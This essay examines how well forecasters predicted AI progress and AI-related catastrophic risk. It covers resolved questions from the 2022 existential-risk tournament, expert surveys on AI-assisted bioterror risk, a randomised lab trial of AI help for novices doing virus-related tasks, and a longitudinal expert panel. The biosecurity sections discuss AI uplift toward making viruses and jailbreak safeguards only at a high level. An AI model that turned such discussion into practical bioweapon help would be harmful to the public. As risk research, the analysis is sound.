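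This defence works better for forecasts of elections than of extinction. The forecasters' records come from short-run questions, and many AI safety researchers do not trust superforecasters on AI. Such a researcher could win by predicting superforecasters' low estimates without believing them. Forecasters can also converge on an answer that is easier to find than the true one. Now that the 2022 tournament's results are public, anyone asked to predict superforecasters' median for extinction from AI can start from 0.38% and adjust it a little, without studying AI.

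Private information raises a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person's chance is 1%, the whole team will miss it about 60% of the time. For unpublished results inside an AI company, each person's chance might be close to zero. Even if someone finds the information, the team's median moves only if many members are persuaded.

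The researchers have more convincing answers to laziness and cheating. Organisers can require people to explain their reasoning, keep team members anonymous and compare each forecast with those of several other teams. In the pandemic experiment, 12 of the 19 people who completed a closing survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. That distortion is small, but the participants had similar records and were not divided into settled camps on the subject. Two groups that expected to disagree would have more reason to distort their answers.

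*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes these methods as a supplement to ordinary scoring, which is easier to defend than replacing it. It also proposes using people's predictions of one another to judge which questions are most revealing, which explanations are most insightful and which measures would reduce a risk most. Forecasters could then earn rewards for finding a crux that skilled people on both sides would consider important, even if those people disagreed about the final probability.

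Another variant rewards people for predicting the views of several schools of thought separately. Karger and colleagues describe a study that identified four such schools on China and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict what each would say. In a version for AI, a participant would predict the forecasts of the median sceptic and the median worried expert. This would test whether she understood both sides without rewarding her for moving her own estimate towards either, but her own forecast for 2100 would remain unscored.

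## The tournament's first 38 questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute used them to check whether people who forecast the near future well were more or less worried about the long run than people who forecast it badly. It found no clear link (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 2025). A clear link in either direction would have given outsiders a reason to trust one side.

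The 38 questions were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their final forecasts covered less than three years.

### Putting different questions on one scale

Some questions asked for the probability of an event, which the Brier score can handle. Others asked for a quantity, such as the cost of hydrogen. For a quantity or a date, participants could give a middle estimate, a low figure with a 5% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 5% chance of being too low. A standard proper scoring rule for such answers penalises each figure separately. If someone gives a chance *t* that a quantity will be below *x*, and it turns out to be *y*, then:

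penalty = *t* × (*y* − *x*) if *y* is above *x*, or (1 − *t*) × (*x* − *y*) if *y* is below *x*

Suppose Grace is 95% sure that a kilogram of hydrogen will cost less than $6. If it costs $7.50, her penalty is 0.95 × 1.50, or about 1.43. If it costs $4.50, her penalty is 0.05 × 1.50, or about 0.08. The large difference discourages her from naming a limit she is not really sure of.

These penalties are in dollars and Brier penalties have no unit, so adding them would make no sense. The usual solution is to subtract the average penalty on a question from each person's penalty, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the penalties vary. The institute reports its comparisons in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation better than the median did better than about 84% of people.

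Such a score shows how someone did compared with other forecasters, who may all have done badly. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* recommends dividing errors by the average error of a naive method, so a result of 2 means the errors were twice as large as the naive method's. The institute instead compared participants with an educated sample of the public and with two rules. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. If a test score had risen from 40% to 50% over the past year, the no-change rule would predict 50% in two years and the trend rule 70%.

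### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The biggest surprises in AI came from three tests of language models and one contest. The MATH test contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The contest was the International Mathematical Olympiad, for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, which for the tests presumably means a score at least as high as the one achieved.

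| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Some participants had suspected they were being too cautious. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's forecasts of AI timelines with the institute, quotes a team that conceded in its notes that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems.

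On climate technology, by contrast, participants expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times.

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about how fast it will improve, and in AI this optimism happened to be closer to the truth. The AI results alone are therefore weak evidence that specialists are better forecasters in general.

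### Equal scores, and two simple rules

Across all scored questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field did about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts may have scored similarly overall partly because each group did better on some subjects than on others, and these differences cancelled out.

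The public sample did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The questions therefore required some knowledge or care. But tournament participants had months to think, teammates to consult and prizes to win, so the gap may reflect effort as much as ability.

Yet individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either simple rule. The institute gives two reasons. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, such as attacks with unusual weapons. Others were about quantities that change slowly, where the existing trend usually continued. Predicting that nothing new will happen works very well on both kinds of question.

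This result is humbling for anyone who claims special insight into the near future, but it doesn't justify preferring low estimates of extinction. The no-change rule would give extinction a probability of zero every year, and would be right every year until extinction happened. The rule would already have done badly on AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly.

### Why the median did better than its members

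The median of many participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. If it does not happen, their Brier penalties average 0.117, while the median forecast of 30% gets 0.09. If it does happen, their penalties average 0.517 and the median gets 0.49. The median has the lower penalty in both cases because the penalty grows with the square of the error, so the forecast furthest from the truth raises the average more than the closest one lowers it.

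Working in groups brought similar benefits in earlier tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a finding that teams in the US intelligence programme were 23% more accurate than individuals, which appears to mean that their Brier scores were 23% lower. Team members could also share information, whereas a median only combines answers already given.

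Combining forecasts removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that nearly everyone makes, which is why the medians for carbon capture were still so far off. Even the combined forecasts showed only weak signs of beating the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend rule. The two groups were far apart on extinction from AI, so the median of all participants on that question would also depend heavily on how many people the organisers had invited from each group.

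### No link between accuracy and worry

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the scored questions with their estimates of several long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. It also divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100.

A weak or moderate link could easily have escaped notice. Luck has a large effect on the score for any one question. Suppose that skill accounts for 5% of the variation between people's scores on a single question, and that the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is 0.3. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck, but only if the luck is different each time. Someone who expected rapid progress in language models did well on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY for much the same reason. If the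 luck in any two of a person's scores has a correlation *c*, then *k* linked questions are worth only this many independent ones:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

With a correlation of just 0.1 between questions, the 38 questions are equivalent to about eight independent ones. The observed correlation with skill is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill, so a weaker measure of skill also moves the observed correlation closer to zero.

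| | If the 38 questions were independent | If luck on them has a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of independent questions | 38 | 8 |
| Share of variation in average scores due to skill | 67% | 30% |
| Correlation that would appear in the data | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| People needed for an 80% chance of detecting it | 130 | 290 |

The tournament began with 169 people, but many left early, and participants answered only some of the questions. In Hadshar's tables, about 30 of the superforecasters answered each of two main questions about AI timelines. If the scored questions had similar numbers of answers, a typical participant's score is based on far fewer than 38 forecasts. Nearly all the superforecasters were included because of their past accuracy, so their skill varies less and is harder to correlate with anything else. The near-zero correlations are good evidence against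 a strong link, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Participants who give the same answer get the same score, so questions on which worried and unworried participants agreed could not show which group was more accurate. Averaging scores over all subjects can also hide a link between worry and accuracy within one subject. If worried participants did slightly better on AI and slightly worse on energy, the two effects would cancel out. A more relevant test would compare participants' estimates of AI risk with their accuracy on the AI questions alone, though it would have even fewer questions.

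Even a true correlation of zero would not make all estimates equally credible. Doctors' skill at spelling is probably unrelated to which of two drugs they think works better, but one of the drugs may still be better. Estimates of a 0.01% and a 30% chance of extinction cannot both be close to the truth, and there are other ways to judge the people who make them, such as whether each person's forecasts are consistent with one another and how well their reasons survive criticism. However, neither sceptics nor worried experts can use these questions to claim that the best forecasters share their view.

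As noted earlier, participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. If skill at predicting opinions were a good substitute for skill at predicting events, the participants who were most accurate on these 38 questions should have given lower estimates too. The results don't support substituting one skill for the other, though the test is too weak to rule it out.

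### Do the AI misses count against the sceptics?

The AI results might still discredit the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. All four outcomes in the table happened. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of this and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But rapid progress in language models made all four more likely. In the extreme case, where the least likely outcome guaranteed the others, each group's chance of all four would equal its lowest probability, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to 4 than to 65, and a fair calculation would also include AI questions with less surprising answers.

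That is still evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better, which mattered to the debate about risk because less worried participants expected progress to slow down. The misses also raise doubts about the superforecasters' very small probabilities. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such surprise among 38 questions would be unremarkable. Several misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, and forecasters who underestimated the chance of AI winning a gold medal may also have underestimated the chance of it killing everyone.

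The opposing argument is that solving mathematics problems is different from causing a catastrophe. Many sceptics already expected very capable AI but doubted that it would lead to extinction. The median superforecaster had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction a 1% chance if AI could cheaply do any job by 2070. Going by these medians, a superforecaster who became certain of such AI would raise their estimate less than fivefold and remain well below the AI experts' 6%.

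People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil expects human-level AI much later than Lifland does, largely because he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of progress towards it. Epoch AI analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments during 2025. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but AI companies' revenue was almost twice what they expected. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

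The revenue figure is a problem for sceptics who accept that AI is improving quickly but expect people to adopt it slowly. Carbon capture supports their view better, because engineers already knew how to do it and it still spread far more slowly than forecasters expected. Revenue is probably the better guide to how fast AI will spread, since software can reach millions of users without anyone building a factory. But sales don't show that people will give AI control of anything dangerous.

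The errors in the AI forecasts therefore justify raising the sceptics' estimates somewhat, because they give reason to expect faster progress, but not raising them to the experts' figures. The errors don't directly test the superforecasters' 1% estimate, which depends on what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. Both groups expect the second outcome, which would provide almost no evidence about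 which group forecasts better.

The 9% is also the median of only five people, and such a small group can be a poor guide to wider opinion. In the tournament, five AI experts gave a median 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the closing survey, the median was 5%.

Some other skilled forecasters gave a much higher probability than the superforecasters' 1%. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, gave a 31% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. Its members had seen ChatGPT by then, and they used a different definition, based on a machine passing for human in a demanding conversation.

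Another question was when a single system would pass a two-hour conversation test with a judge trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100. A qualifying system in 2030 would be too early for the superforecasters' range but just inside the experts' range.

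Questions about the share of people in rich countries who work, and about software's share of the American economy, may reveal more about AI's effects on society than another benchmark would, though they are still far from measuring catastrophe. Other questions will do little to show which of the two groups forecasts better, whatever happens. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so their forecasts will be about equally accurate.

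Adding more questions would help only a little, because luck on one question is correlated with luck on others. At a correlation of 0.1, 38 questions are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and 76 would be equivalent to about nine. Questions on unrelated subjects would help more, as would questions on which worried and unworried people disagree.

The longer horizon may matter more than the extra questions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledges that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such long periods. Once the 2030 answers are known, the institute can check whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 are still the most accurate after eight years. If they are not, accuracy in predicting events a year ahead will be a poor reason to trust anyone's estimate for 2100.

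## Expert forecasts of AI-assisted biological risk, and two tests of them

Two sets of forecasts about AI and biology have already been tested. In the first, a survey asked experts how much more likely a man-made epidemic would become if AI matched top virologists on a written test. They expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. In the second set, forecasters predicted how much AI would help beginners with real laboratory work, and a randomised trial found that it helped far less than they expected.

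### A test that AI passed early

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026. The resulting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, came out in July 2025.

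| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

In the second and third rows, a good result on a written test raised the estimate slightly more (1.5%) than the assumption that half of all non-experts could actually make a dangerous virus (1.25%). The difference is too small to mean much, but the second assumption ought to be far more alarming. Perhaps the experts took a high test score as a sign of many other abilities, including the ability to help skilled attackers. Or they may have raised their estimates by a similar amount for anything that sounded like a serious advance.

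The 0.4% in the last row is the forecast if several measures are adopted together. Developers would keep their most capable models proprietary, so that nobody could download and modify them, and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. However, nobody had tried these policies together, and neither of the later tests examined this forecast.

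These experts were better qualified than the small group in the 2022 tournament, many of whom were graduate students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But only about 3% of the roughly 1,500 people invited completed the survey, which they were told would take 5 to 15 hours. Those willing to spend that long probably took the danger more seriously than those who were not.

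The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions by expert virologists about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Most respondents thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, reported that OpenAI's model o3 could already do so. This was within a few months of the forecast, and more than five years earlier than most respondents had expected. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

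Other results make it unlikely that o3 was just lucky. Justen (*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, 2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. On the text-only part of the virology test, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists, and the best score had risen more than fourfold since November 2022. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

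### Did the experts change their estimates?

When the survey came out, TIME concluded that present-day AI could make man-made pandemics five times as likely. The experts had said their estimates would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI passed the test, and it had passed. A consistent forecaster who had given both figures should now say 1.5%.

People may not do what they said they would, so the institute planned to survey the same experts again. It told TIME that this would take months, and it does not appear to have published any results.

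The closest substitute is a later survey of different people, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After the trial's organisers approached it in August 2025, the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. By then o3's result had been public for months. The question was also slightly broader than before, because an outbreak now counted if it did $1 trillion of damage. Yet the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

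This suggests that the forecast of 1.5% did not predict how specialists would react. The different mix of people is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in the first survey. Some of the new respondents may not have known about the test result. Others may have counted on safeguards, although TIME noted in July that the law did not require DNA companies to screen what they sold. Passing the test may also have seemed less impressive once it had happened. People asked to imagine an AI that rivals top virologists may picture something able to run a laboratory, whereas o3 was a chatbot that still made mistakes.

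The outcome in 2028 will not show which estimate was better. A year without such an epidemic would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by odds of only about 1.01 to 1. The second test directly examined a more useful question, which is whether skill at answering virology questions helps people do virology.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological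 questions.

Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. The three core tasks were similar to the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

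| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone. The clearest difference was in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But with five tasks, one such result could easily arise by chance. The people with AI also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without reached that step.

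After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but it may not have helped at all, and it very probably did not triple the chance of success.

Nine successes are too few to conclude much more. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because they had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. If success on the three core tasks had been unrelated, only 1% or 2% of participants would have completed them all. The main result therefore depended heavily on how many unusually capable people happened to be in each group. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting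 the effect.

### Who predicted the result best

Before the results were known, the institute's 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table also shows what the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
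| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the forecasting error for the AI group. If 27% of such novices could complete the tasks with AI, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 1 in 280. The forecast for the internet group was much less wrong. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer of 76 novices would succeed about 9% of the time.

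The trial is strong evidence that most forecasters expected too many novices to succeed with AI, because a success rate of 27% would be hard to miss in a trial of this size. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling from 3% to 6%, so it is weak evidence about how much AI changed a novice's chances.

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. To test how much this order depended on who had answered, Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the respondents, and the order stayed the same more than 75% of the time. None of their comparisons between one group and the others was statistically significant, and there were only 17 virologists, so this is modest evidence in the superforecasters' favour.

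Virologists' largest mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, perhaps because people who learned a skill long ago forget how hard it was, or because the students they know have teachers. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' model estimated a multiplier of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a wide range around it. Virologists might therefore have come first if the question had been how much AI helps, although the ratio of two medians is a crude measure of the uplift (the gain from having AI) that forecasters expected.

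Superforecasters also gave the lowest forecasts, and low forecasts happened to be right. In the 2022 tournament, the same tendency to forecast low had helped them on hydrogen and carbon capture but hurt them on AI benchmarks. We can't tell from one trial whether they understood novices better or were just less inclined to expect success.

### Saying beforehand what would change an estimate

Active Site wanted the forecasters to record in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. Suppose Hana puts the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic at 0.3%. She gives a 40% chance that many novices with AI will succeed and a 60% chance that few will. She commits to raising her estimate to 0.6% if many succeed and lowering it to 0.1% if few do.

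Without that record, people could easily explain the result away. A worried person could say that novices were never the real danger, and a sceptic could have said the same if 40% of them had succeeded. A written commitment makes either excuse easier to spot. It can also show that an experiment isn't worth running because no result would change anyone's estimate.

There can be good reasons to depart from such a commitment. Hana may find out that the trial was harder than she expected, or that the AI group hardly used the AI. She should then be able to say what she learned and why it matters, and others can judge whether she would have accepted the same excuse if the result had been the opposite.

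Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Lowering an estimate makes sense for someone who had expected AI to help more than it did. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time.

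The size of the fall is less certain. The main text of Parry and colleagues' post gives 0.3% as the starting median for all 77 people, but a footnote gives 0.2%, so the apparent drop is no bigger than this discrepancy. The estimate from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. They had started somewhat lower than the rest, but the gap was small compared with the range across the whole group, where a quarter had said 0.005% or less and a quarter 1% or more. As with the 38 tournament questions, accuracy was only weakly related to how worried people were.

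The post offers an indirect check on whether people changed their forecasts as much as they had said they would, though it does not compare each person's stated and actual changes. The institute asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models.

| Imagined success rate with AI in 2026 | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, with 5% for the internet group | 0.7% |
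| 50% | 1.3% |

Before the real trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. These answers imply that going from 27% to 5% should cut an estimate by more than half, but the median estimate fell by about a third. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a jump from 5% to 25% in one year would show that AI was improving very fast, while a result of 25% in the first trial would not have. Even so, hypothetical results seem to have changed people's estimates more than real ones did in both surveys.

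Answers about laboratory ability were similar in the two surveys. In the first, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. In the second, which had mostly different kinds of respondents, the median was 1.3% if half of novices completed the core tasks. Forecasters also thought success in the trial would correlate closely with the ability to build influenza. A laboratory result therefore looks like a better crux than a written test, because people seem to agree more about what it would mean.

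Estimates were also much closer together in the second round than in the first. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that evidence builds consensus, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, and people often move towards a group's average when they see it. To separate the two effects, the institute would have needed to show some respondents only the trial results.

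### Why the forecasts erred in opposite directions

Specialists underestimated how well AI would do on the written test and then overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The two surveys had different respondents, so possibly no one made both mistakes. The mistakes are also compatible, because AI can do better than expected on a written test and still help beginners less than expected in the laboratory.

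The virology test measures how well a model answers when an expert has already described the problem, chosen the relevant details and used the right terms. The trial measured what beginners could get done, which required them to notice that something was wrong, describe it, recognise bad answers and carry out good ones themselves. A beginner can fail at any of these steps even when the model is excellent at answering questions.

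Hong and colleagues found signs of trouble at several of these steps. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might show a problem a beginner cannot describe. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests some skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

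Many people have relied on the need for tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice, to stop amateurs from making bioweapons. The trial supports this view less than its main result suggests. Growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the participants without AI or a teacher succeeded, far more than the designers had expected. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where they first had to work out which materials to use, and the models often got this wrong.

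A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models supports this. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 article from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans find that the models often gave incorrect advice, so poor manual skill was not the only reason participants failed. This affects how long the result will hold, because better models can stop giving bad advice, even though they will not quickly give people years of practice. The same analysis found that models from 2026 were more accurate.

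*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, so their argument should be taken seriously, but it is not a measurement. In the trial, more than nine in ten people failed to complete three basic tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience was clearly an obstacle. It is still unclear how much it would hinder someone with more time and better advice.

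### Newer models and other users

The trial could understate or overstate what a real attacker would achieve. Someone planning an attack could take longer than eight weeks, or ask or recruit a knowledgeable friend. But they would also have to find materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate tasks into one project and hide what they were doing, none of which the participants had to do. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do.

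Studies of computer-based work show much larger gains. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a 2026 study in which novices answered eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but they often did worse than the models alone, so the users limited performance even when the task required no laboratory skill. These gains are in answering questions, and the Active Site trial had already shown that much of the benefit of good answers can be lost before an experiment is finished.

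Neither study covers people who already have the skills. In 2026, Anthropic gave written planning tasks to 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Experts judged none of the plans fully workable. Trained people can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next, so AI may help them more than it helps novices. Trained people are far fewer than novices, but each starts much closer to being dangerous. A randomised laboratory trial with experienced biologists would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

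Even a precise result would have to be turned into a probability of disaster. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to do this for attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. In the model, if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly risk would rise from about 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimates of the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

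Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, gives a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. Because that range is so wide, the model is more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for producing a number. One of the least certain inputs is how many people would ever want to do this, which no laboratory trial can measure.

The Active Site result falls short of Righetti's threshold. A standard approximation puts the effect of AI on completing the core tasks between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of seven. Similar novices using mid-2025 models over eight weeks are therefore unlikely to see a gain of 10 points on influenza, which is harder than the virus in the trial.

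The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey thought laboratory success would raise risk much less than Righetti did. A fivefold advantage for novices with AI only about doubled their estimates of the risk, whereas Righetti's scenario raised it almost sevenfold. The difference may come mostly from the questions. The survey counted accidents as well as attacks, and helping novices would hardly change the risk of an accident at an established laboratory. Righetti's scenario also included help with planning an attack.

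Active Site intends to repeat the trial. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77, and chance alone would usually change the result by more than that.

These forecasts stay very close to the results of a single trial, which tested models that are now more than a year old. The improvement in the models' advice suggests that forecasters who had just overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory may have corrected too far. If a repeat of the trial finds that 25% of participants succeed with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters would have to roughly double their estimates of the risk to be consistent with their recorded answers.

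## Repeated surveys of AI experts as AI advanced in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey of AI experts that it plans to run for at least three years. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the survey can help show whether experts became more worried as the technology improved. The experts now expect AI to have a larger impact than they expected in 2025. There is much less evidence on whether they also think a catastrophe is more likely.

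### Asking the same people again

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three survey rounds, called waves. At least one wave was completed by each of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each wave has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-explained answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

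When surveys question new people each time, a change in the average may mean only that different people answered. Questioning the same people removes this problem and also makes small changes easier to detect. If *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then:

margin of the change = √(first margin² + second margin² − 2 × *r* × first margin × second margin)

With two separate samples, *r* is zero, and if each survey has a margin of error of four points, the change between them has a margin of 5.7 points. If the same people answer both times and *r* is 0.8, the margin for the change falls to 2.5 points.

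A panel has its own weaknesses. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. Members can also compare their forecasts with other people's, so their forecasts may converge even if they learn nothing new about AI.

The experts who joined differed somewhat from those the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed. But those survey waves focused on AI's progress and uses. The correction might matter more for questions about catastrophe, on which effective altruists tend to have strong views.

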